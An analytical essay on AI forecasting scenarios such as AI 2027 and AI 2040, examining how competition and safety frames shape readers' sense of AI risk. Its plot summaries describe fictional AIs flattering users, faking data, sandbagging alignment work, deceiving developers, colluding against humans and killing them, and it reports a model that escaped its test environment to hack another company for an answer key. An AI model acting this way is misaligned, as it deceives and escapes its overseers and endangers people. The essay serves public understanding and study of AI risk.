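# How narrative forecasting scenarios about advanced AI shape public understanding of risk

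## What a narrative forecasting scenario is

A narrative forecasting scenario is a forecast written as a story. It describes a dated sequence of events that its authors present as a possible future, not as fiction. American military analysts began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell adopted them around 1970. Since 2024, people who study advanced AI have revived the form. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. They say that it describes one of many possible futures, that it is not a recommendation, and that their goal is predictive accuracy.

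Because a narrative forecasting scenario places events at particular times, anyone can check it later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable AI progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the story, and by July 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75% based on new data.

### How it differs from other writing about the future

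Most AI forecasts, unlike narrative scenarios, estimate the probability that a single event will happen by a given date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND. In early 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was about 2033 for a less demanding milestone. These forecasts estimate when a milestone will be reached, but not who will build the system, how governments will respond or what will happen in the month after.

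A full story fills those gaps, but Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that it is far less likely to come true than a few targeted claims because its writer is bound to get many details wrong. He sees the two methods as complementary. By working through every step, a writer can discover that a possibility is more coherent than expected, or that it has plot holes nobody can fix.

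A narrative scenario has to give each event a date, even when its writers think a wide range of years is possible. The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely single year (the mode) for advanced AI to arrive. Their median dates, by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

Fiction about the future does not have to be accurate. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025) describes a set of novellas about contested AI futures, with branching paths and ambiguous outcomes, as "not predictions, but provocations". To outsiders, a forecasting scenario can look much like fiction. A New York Times column that ran in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described AI 2027 as "rigorously researched science fiction", and the team did bring in a blogger, Scott Alexander, to turn its forecast into a narrative. Kokotajlo distinguishes the two by the order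 of writing. He argues that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, while a forecaster should start from the present and ask what would really happen next. This is a sensible test for writers, but readers can't apply it because the finished text looks the same either way.

A policy proposal sets out what people should do, usually without a plot. For example, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management belong at the core of national AI strategy. But a proposal can also be written as a story. In *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the American and Chinese governments act together to hold back the most powerful AI until 2040. *AI 2040* has dates and a chain of events, just as *AI 2027* does, but its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. The definition above therefore depends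 on what authors claim for a text rather than on its form.

In a wargame, the players decide much of what happens. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. RAND's staff wrote the crisis, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (programs that take actions on their own). Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president on security, and had to recommend a response. Girven counts 52 such sessions in about a year, each two hours long and built on one of nine crises. The genre is older than the current wave of stories. Developers built the first version of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI futures, in 2018, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

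### The ideas behind the plots

The timetables in these stories are fast because AI does AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier", which covers improvements in training methods but not gains from buying more computing power. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

Suppose that, with human researchers only, the computing power needed to train a model (a trained AI system) of a given ability halves every year. At a multiplier of 100, it halves every 3.65 days. This cannot go on for long. By the arithmetic in *AI 2027*, if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AI researchers run into the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

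Sarma and colleagues use the term recursive self-improvement for the full feedback loop, in which AI automates all or nearly all AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. They add that AI already contributes to its own improvement in limited ways, such as by helping to write code. Because of this loop, a writer can place superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, within months of advanced AI instead of decades.

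Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen because nobody programs a modern AI's behaviour line by line. Developers first train a large network to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and respect a written list of goals and rules. They can watch what the resulting model does, but they cannot look up what goals it has learned. A model that answers honestly in every test may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to be honest only about things the testers can check, and the testers could not tell which. To find out, researchers would have to read the model's goals from the network's internal workings, and the techniques available when AI 2027 was written were not good enough for that.

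A misaligned system is not always dangerous. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagined a chatbot that its makers rewarded for long conversations. It starts stalling to keep people talking, and the makers notice and change the reward. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes a severity scale. At Level 5, corrective measures do not work and few options remain for containing the harm. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually more often than all at once, which makes it hard to portray in a story that needs a decisive scene.

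### From Herman Kahn to AI 2027

The word "scenario" came to strategy from the film business, where it meant the outline of a proposed film. Leo Rosten, a humourist and screenwriter who also worked for RAND, suggested it to his colleagues there, according to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024). Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst who spent much of the 1950s studying the likelihood and consequences of nuclear war, made the method famous. EBSCO, the reference publisher, traces the use of scenarios in planning to his work of that decade. The scenarios in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) included casualty estimates and, as Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts, descriptions of how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards.

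Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as an attempt to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. He valued the detail because it forces analysts to deal with matters they could skip in an abstract discussion, and reveals branch points, the decisions that lead to alternative endings. He denied that he was predicting anything. When critics complained that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead, he replied that nobody yet knew what that reality was. He conceded that a scenario dramatises the possibilities it focuses on and may do little or nothing for the others.

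Shell's planners knew Kahn's work. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls that the company's French arm tried the approach by combining two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's oil rules, into four possible futures. The managers found that these didn't help them make decisions, so the planners turned to studying what the main actors, such as Iran, would want to do. Shell began experimenting with scenarios in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973. Wack argued that ordinary forecasts are usually about right, so people trust them, but that they fail when the world changes, which is when a company most needs them. He wanted to change how managers thought by showing them several futures side by side. According to a later article in Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's method was never really about predicting.

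*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the scenario archives, disputes the legend that grew up around Wack's success. According to this history, Shell also used scenarios to answer the claim, made by oil-exporting countries and environmental critics, that oil was a limited resource, and it passed the first batch to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from the exporters. So even scenarios whose authors said they were not predicting the future were used to convey a message to people outside the company.

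Kokotajlo did intend *What 2026 looks like* as a prediction. He posted it on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from his story quickly, but much of it did not. He foresaw training runs costing over $100 million and a shift from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering. Some of his dates were off, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out. He put American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, but they came in 2022. He also predicted that AI-driven propaganda would split the internet into ideological territories, and has since told Collier that he was probably wrong about that.

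The recent wave of scenarios began with Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, followed by AI 2027 in April 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of an exercise in the spring of 2025. AI 2040 appeared in July 2026, and Snyder's *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* followed in November.

### Frames

Two writers can describe the same future and leave their readers worried about different things. Communication researchers study this as framing, and their usual starting point is Entman (1993). *Framing* defines the act as "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is American news during the cold war, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem and communist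 rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression as atheistic, and offered US support for the other side as the remedy. Not every frame does all four, and one sentence can do several.

Two frames compete in writing about advanced AI. In a competition frame, the main danger is that a rival country or company gets advanced AI first. In a safety frame, the main danger is the AI itself, whoever builds it. Here is a sentence about an invented company, Corvane, in a competition frame:

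> Corvane has trained a model that does the work of its own researchers, and it would be reckless to leave the company short of chips while a Chinese rival is three months behind.

And in a safety frame:

> Corvane has trained a model that does the work of its researchers, and it would be reckless to let that model build the next one before anyone can check what goals it has learned.

| Function | Competition frame | Safety frame |
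|---|---|---|
| Problem | A rival may get ahead | An AI with unknown goals may build a stronger one |
| Cause | The rival's progress and Corvane's shortage of chips | Training produces goals that nobody can check |
| Moral judgement | Holding the company back is reckless | Going ahead blind is reckless |
| Remedy | More chips | Wait until someone can check |

The two sentences begin with the same thirteen words, and the event those words describe fits either frame. If AI speeds up AI research, a three-month lead is a bigger advantage, so the rival matters more. The speed-up also leaves less time to find out what goals the model has. Both sentences could be true of the same company on the same day. They differ mostly because the first doesn't mention the model's goals and the second doesn't mention China. Entman holds that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes.

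The choice of cause affects which responses people favour. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, Smith and colleagues found that players facing the same attack favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The exercise had only four runs, with invited participants, so this is limited evidence for a general claim.

Wording alone can have a large effect too. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that the safer programme would save 200, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome.

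Entman locates frames in the writer, the text, the reader and the surrounding culture, and these need not match, so finding a frame in a text does not show that readers have absorbed it. Readers can miss an idea that the writer stresses on every page, or seize on a passing mention because it fits what they already believe. Someone who has followed years of news about rivalry with China may come to a story about AI with a competition frame already partly formed.

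That leaves three questions, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. What does the text emphasise? Counting topics is a start, but position, repetition and the ending count as well. So does the room the story leaves for people to change course, which is one of the things *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines in texts about AI.
2. What do readers take from it? The takeaway is whatever a reader names as the main point afterwards. The readers of most interest are non-specialists, people who do not work on AI or AI policy research, and they include most politicians and journalists.
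3. Which of the writer's choices connect the two? The best evidence would come from giving comparable readers versions of one story that differ in a single choice, such as the ending or the nationality of the rival, and asking each group what the story was about.

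## How AI 2027 builds its plot

AI 2027 took more than a year to write. At OpenAI, Kokotajlo had written internal reports on how a race to human-level AI might unfold. The Star recounts that after he left, he teamed up with Eli Lifland, a researcher with a strong forecasting record. Lifland wrote most of a first draft in early 2024. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), he explains that people often said AI might take over without working out what that would look like. He and his colleagues wanted a scenario that followed events all the way through. They also hoped a story would reach more readers than an abstract argument and feel more real.

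### How the team wrote it

Thomas Larsen, who had founded a policy group, joined the team in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on computing power and security. The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until the ending. Then they scrapped it and started over. On the website they mention doing this once, but in the PDF edition of *AI 2027* they say they did it "many times".

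AI 2027 follows what its team thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far governments would step in, then fills in details the team knew were individually unlikely. For example, the team had to decide what the AIs want, and Lifland recalls giving the answer they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They did not pick the likeliest event at every step because the story would then have been too calm. In Lifland's example, every month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. The best guess for any single month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three.

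*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a form of wargame, and its team still offers one. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a session that moves month by month from the point where an American company has built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. The roles include the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China and the press. Because someone plays China, the game produces Chinese moves in every round, which may be one reason the US-China rivalry runs so steadily through the finished story. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

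The blogger Scott Alexander began volunteering part-time on AI 2027 in October 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten. He rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. His co-authors write in the foreword that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Lifland says Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but probably contributed a great deal to its success.

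The team wrote the "race" ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say this ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The team tried for a while to write a slowdown lasting longer than two or three months, but they could not make the politics believable. Lifland adds that they worried a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

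Kokotajlo distinguishes forecasts from fiction by whether the writer starts from the present or from an ending. By that test, the race ending is a forecast and the slowdown ending is partly fiction. AI 2027 acknowledges this, but readers who click from one ending to the other see the same style and level of detail in both.

### Where the material sits

The website has four layers. The main story is told in dated chapters, fifteen of them before the plot divides, next to a panel of changing statistics. Readers can click to open boxes within the chapters. The third layer is well over a hundred footnotes, and the fourth is five research supplements on separate pages, which cover computing power, security, AI goals, when an AI will first be able to do a top engineer's coding, and how fast progress will be after that. In the PDF, the boxes become 23 appendices.

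The supplements relate to the story in different ways. Dean's figures on computing power came early and went into the story almost unchanged. The supplement on AI goals grew out of a list of hypotheses, and the team picked one for the plot. The supplements on dates and speed mostly explain the authors' reasoning rather than determine the plot, because moving the whole story by a year would have taken too much rewriting.

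Anyone can follow the plot from the main story alone, but AI 2027 presents many of its views on alignment, the work of getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend, in the other layers.

### From OpenBrain to Agent-4

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often get it wrong. The scenario does not yet use the safety frame or the competition frame. In late 2025, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is building the world's biggest data centres and training AI to do AI research. It does this to compete with other American companies and with China, whose leading company is called DeepCent in the scenario.

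The same chapter has the first long passage framed around safety. The main story explains how training gives a model "drives" and why OpenBrain's alignment team cannot tell whether its new model, Agent-1, is really honest. A box gives the reasons in more detail.

AI 2027 then presents 2026 mainly as a competition. Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's work on better training methods by 50%. The concern in the main story is that China might steal the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and gain nearly as much speed. Only a footnote mentions safety researchers' concern that the speed-up will make it harder for people to follow what is happening and make it safe.

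By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is six months behind. Its leader pools the country's AI research under DeepCent, and the Communist Party leadership wonders whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, since its spies may get only one chance. The last chapter of 2026 is mostly about jobs. Junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

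In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research on training methods. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and wanted to survive, it could probably hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. The main story includes this finding, but the officials who see the model a month later are most interested in how well it hacks. China then steals the model, and a box describes the theft in detail, with about 25 servers each leaking 4% of the file in an operation that takes less than two hours. The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent that do little damage, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

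Agent-3, which arrives in March, reasons in long lists of numbers that AI 2027 calls "neuralese", whereas earlier models reasoned in written English that researchers could read. The main story presents this as an engineering breakthrough that makes the model smarter. Only readers who open an expandable box learn that people can no longer read the model's thoughts, and that the authors would have written a more optimistic story if AIs had kept thinking in English. The main story first mentions the problem six months later, in half a sentence. The loss of readable reasoning is probably the most important safety fact a reader can miss, because the slowdown ending depends on reversing it.

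AI 2027 devotes only one chapter before September, April, entirely to safety. Agent-3 flatters its users, hides its failures and sometimes invents data. As training continues, researchers catch it doing so less often, either because it has become more honest or because it has become better at lying. The main story leaves this unresolved, but according to the accompanying box, Agent-3 is not plotting against OpenBrain, though it tries to do what looks good to the company instead of what is good. The box also describes how researchers test it. They might ask it to judge the same plan twice, wiping its memory in between, and tell it first that the plan is OpenBrain's and then that it is a competitor's. They also set up honeypots, which are false opportunities to misbehave.

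From May to July, the story turns to security, speed and jobs. The government tightens security at OpenBrain, and the company sidelines or fires some staff who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. In July, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, and hiring of new programmers nearly stops. Outside testers find that, after some extra training, the model can guide amateurs through making a biological weapon. This danger comes from people misusing AI, so it fits neither frame well.

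The August section is mostly about competition with China. The White House considers seizing other American companies' data centres for OpenBrain and asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese ones. China is two months behind, and its AIs multiply its research speed by 10, compared with 25 for America's. The president wonders whether the AIs are on America's side, and a small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. But the intelligence agencies see even this safety problem as part of the competition, because they mainly fear that a rogue AI would escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary.

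AI 2027 shifts to a safety frame when Agent-4 appears in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so about a year passes for them each week. The main story states outright that Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and distinguished honest answers from honest-looking ones only in a narrow area. Agent-4 therefore cares about succeeding and advancing AI research, and treats everything else as a constraint, as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. The longest box in the story traces how this misalignment develops over seven stages, from a harmless text predictor to a group of AIs deliberately deceiving its makers.

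Researchers catch Agent-4 through two kinds of evidence. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been putting some of its ability into deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes that read its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover that its work gives no reason for. Neither result is conclusive, and the probes, for instance, often raise false alarms.

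AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that such scheming would go undetected. The plot depends on the scheming being discovered, because otherwise nobody would have a decision to make. Someone who reads only the main story could easily conclude that a company in OpenBrain's position would probably notice in time.

### How much is about China and how much about alignment

A rough count of the 102 paragraphs in the main story before the plot divides, excluding boxes, footnotes and charts, gives some idea of the balance between China and alignment. A paragraph counts towards China if it mentions the country, DeepCent or Chinese spies, and towards alignment if it deals with an AI's goals or honesty, or with whether people can control it. Some paragraphs count towards both. Another person applying the same rules might classify several paragraphs differently, and a one-line paragraph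 counts as much as a long one.

| Chapters | Paragraphs | China | Alignment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2026 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| January to July 2027 | 41 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| August 2027 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| September and October 2027 | 22 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 102 | 23 | 33 | 6 |

About a third of the paragraphs in AI 2027's main story deal with alignment, and a little under a quarter deal with China. Each topic has 18 paragraphs up to the end of August, and alignment moves ahead only in the last two chapters. Counting the boxes would make the gap much wider, because three of them, on training, OpenBrain's alignment plan and how the AIs' goals change, contain more text about alignment than the main story's 33 alignment paragraphs combined.

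AI 2027 uses its paragraphs about alignment and China differently, which the count does not show. Before September, most of the alignment paragraphs explain things such as how training works or what researchers cannot find out. Until then, the worst any AI does on its own initiative is flatter people and fake results. The paragraphs about China contain most of the action, including the theft, the retaliation and the hunt for the last spy. They also build suspense. The chapter on China's awakening ends with its leaders wondering whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model, and the answer comes three chapters later. The gap between the United States and China, given in months, works as a countdown. Two of the fifteen chapter titles name China, and one names alignment.

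So for most of the story before the vote, a reader who wants to know what happens next is mainly wondering about the race.

### The vote

In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times. The public is furious, Congress sends subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

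The committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally. The researchers who want to stop argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious risk of an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. If OpenBrain slows down, America loses its lead unless it can sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

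The question is therefore about safety, and the rivalry is a reason to answer it one way. The story branches here. Readers choose between two endings on the website, and the committee's vote is 6–4 in both, so the outcome would flip if two members changed their votes. AI 2027 doesn't name the members or show how any of them decides.

### The race ending

In the race ending published by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

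From here the main story is about safety, but the rivalry keeps giving people reasons to hand power to the AI. Agent-5 offers to help the military win the arms race, and the delighted committee gives it more freedom. China's leader, frightened partly by his own safety experts, offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning.

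In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each then warns its own country's military about the other side's new weapons, and each country gives its AI more control over factories and defence. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace deal and agree to replace their AIs with a single one, Consensus-1, which serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. By 2030 its factories are running out of space, and it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then uses drones to kill the survivors.

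The extinction scene is in the main story, while doubts about it appear in a footnote and an interview. The footnote, attached to the September box, says Agent-4 could quite plausibly care about humans to some extent. In the AXRP interview, Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. He recalls that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

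### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes the other way, OpenBrain first cuts off the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to write to each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work. Because the copies can no longer agree on a story, they contradict each other and expose what Agent-4 was hiding. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

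The company then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot much because people can read its thoughts. This also lets researchers see how each training attempt goes wrong and try again. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. The main story outlines the training strategy, and a box (Appendix T in the PDF) gives more detail.

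AI 2027 returns to the theme of competition before OpenBrain has an aligned model. In November 2027, when OpenBrain has only Safer-1 and DeepCent is catching up, the president transfers most of the computing power of five other American companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. In February 2028, he chooses to pursue outright victory over China. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April, some of its researchers beg for more time to check that the system is safe, but DeepCent is close behind, so they don't get more time.

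In the story where the committee chooses safety, America wins the race. DeepCent's AI is misaligned, and in July it secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. OpenBrain's AI accepts. Around 2030 a bloodless coup topples the Chinese government, elections follow, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

The slowdown ending gives more room to the concentration of power than the race ending does. A small committee now controls the world's most powerful AIs, and some of its members fantasise about taking over. The main story raises the problem, and two boxes discuss power grabs and who would rule afterwards. Lifland says this ending may not be a great one, because a few people could end up with so much power.

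He also says that all the authors would agree that the people in the slowdown ending could not be very confident of success. They had a few months, which happened to be enough. The reader Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 does nothing when people discover its scheming, since it runs the company's cybersecurity and could see the discussions. In the team's post on reactions to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He replied that Agent-4 may be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee may have acted before it could find out. He added that anyone who thinks Agent-4 could have talked its way out can treat that as an objection to the slowdown ending, since it already does so in the race ending.

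### What the authors say they wanted

AI 2027 presents both endings as predictions and recommends neither. A footnote to the foreword says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. It denies that the scenario does this and expresses hope that the events described never happen.

A box just before the vote makes the same point about the slowdown ending, which shows what AI 2027 considers most likely to leave humans in control after such a bad start. AI 2027 favors slowing down at the vote but rejects many of the other decisions in both branches. On the website, readers have to open the box to see this explanation, and in the PDF it is the last of the 23 appendices.

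AI 2040 sets out the actual recommendations promised earlier. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the delay lasts a few months, and power passes to one company and one country.

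## How other AI scenarios rank safety, competition and jobs

Most of the action in AI 2027 concerns the rivalry with China, but its decisive vote is about safety. Other writers rank the dangers differently, including some who expect much the same from the technology. Five texts published between June 2024 and July 2026 cover much of the range. A reader can compare them by the threat, the decision that matters, who makes it, the remedy shown and the ending. Two are essays rather than stories, and they show what a writer gives up by leaving out a plot.

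### A race that America has to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. He then founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI. His June 2024 essay series is 165 pages and about 50,000 words long, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) extends two trends. The computing power behind the best models grows about threefold a year, and better algorithms add a similar gain. Together they give a roughly tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that another jump of that size, helped by turning chatbots into agents, would produce human-level AI by 2027. Hundreds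 of millions of copies could then do a decade of research on algorithms in a year or less.

So far this is close to AI 2027, but the two differ over what to do about it. Aschenbrenner names four challenges: building enormous data centres and the power plants to run them, protecting the labs' secrets from China, controlling AI that is smarter than people, and staying ahead of China. He takes the control problem seriously, writing that it is unsolved but solvable and that failure could easily be catastrophic. But two of his four challenges are about China, and he uses his strongest language for staying ahead of it, where he says "the free world's very survival" is at stake. In his introduction, he describes an all-out race with the Chinese Communist Party as the lucky outcome and an all-out war as the unlucky one, without mentioning an agreement as a third possibility.

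In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the US government makes the key decision. He expects it to start some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no startup can handle superintelligence. His outline stops while the endgame is under way in a secure government room, so readers don't learn whether the project keeps control of the AI it builds.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both AI 2027 and AI 2040, sees that as a weakness of most proposals. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) lists *Situational Awareness* among the plans that nobody has publicly worked through as a scenario in nearly as much depth as his team's plan. He argues that abstract plans are meant to fit many possible futures, which makes their tradeoffs and contradictions harder to find. Larsen has a competing plan to promote, but he is right about this case. If a national project is two months ahead of China, its leaders must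 decide whether to spend that lead on safety. The AI 2027 team had to depict that decision in their scenario, which Aschenbrenner did not have to do in *Situational Awareness*.

### A story in which the AI is the enemy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote AI 2027, writes in *Book Review* that the first of the book's three parts makes the basic case that AI is dangerous and the second tells a science fiction story about how disaster might happen. The story comes with caveats that it is only an example.

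The scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model named Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Galvanic gives Sable a large set of maths problems. Like AI 2027's Agent-3, Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of a human language. A global pandemic eventually follows in several waves, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's list of the changes it made for its video version. The scenario ends in extinction, as the title of this part of the book, "One Extinction Scenario", indicates.

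Sable appears on the first page, whereas AI 2027 does not introduce its first plotting AI until September 2027, after most of the story has passed. Galvanic's safety measures work for a while, and that early success makes the company complacent. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as the general pattern, in which companies keep building stronger models, each held back by a collection of clever tricks, until one is smart enough to get past them. The decision that matters is therefore to keep building, and companies make it repeatedly. No committee votes on Sable, and the story has no second ending in which people choose better.

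On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the authors wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones. If Galvanic had simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, Sable might easily have become superintelligent, and the story could have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 straight to chapter 9.

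The book gives its remedy in the third part, after the story. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, also on the website, says that extra time helps only if humanity uses it to change course. It says the world could become "a little more secure" by requiring DNA laboratories to check orders for dangerous sequences or by making the internet much harder to hack. The story isn't set in a particular year, so nobody can grade it as Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027, but it also won't go out of date when a year passes without a catastrophe.

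### A deal with the rival

The AI 2027 team shares the fear of a misaligned superintelligence but gives it a different plot in AI 2040. Kokotajlo ranked the dangers on a podcast in July 2026, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives his order:

1. Loss of control of the AI
2. Concentration of power in a few companies or people
3. A third world war
4. Mass job loss
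5. Misuse by terrorists and other weak actors

He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies keep racing. As evidence that this loss has already begun, he cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. Jobs come fourth, but he connects them to power, arguing that a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to care what happens to them.

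AI 2040 starts from a timeline much like AI 2027's, in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030. A series of alarming incidents convinces the US government that it has no control over events, and its analysts warn that slowing down alone would let China pull ahead. In 2029 the president proposes joint regulation, and China agrees. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team assumed America would act wisely but required everyone else to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them. China has reason to accept because it shares the fear of losing control and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie.

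Because the two sides don't trust each other, the plot turns on verification. It works like this:

- Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so both governments can watch where new ones go.
- Customer records and electricity use reveal most of the existing chips. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them.
- Those chips move to data centres that the other side can inspect.
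- If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since it began. One way to do this without starting a war is to put new data centres in third countries, with America building in Mongolia and China in Canada.

The last provision exists because a long truce makes the next race more dangerous. The world would have ten or even a hundred times more computing power by then, and AI research would speed up accordingly.

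AI companies keep improving their models under a rising limit on capability until the mid-2030s, when everyone pauses at roughly the level of the best human experts. Inspectors and rival AIs watch these systems closely while the systems work on alignment. Around 2040, people hand over what the team calls the sovereignty layer of government, such as final control over nuclear weapons, to AIs they are confident are aligned. Elected leaders still make everyday policy. Superintelligence is developed after this handover.

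Alexander says that superintelligence arrives soon after the handover in this ending "for narrative flow", although he thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long. He says the team also moved a discussion of how to divide up the galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement, because it might put off policymakers in Washington.

Readers of AI 2040 could easily miss how unlikely the team considers its scenario. In their preface, Kokotajlo and colleagues predict only what would follow from the plan, not that governments will adopt it. They give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4–17% that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. AI 2027's slowdown ending also shows a fortunate outcome that its writers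 did not expect, but AI 2040 does so throughout.

### What critics made of AI 2040

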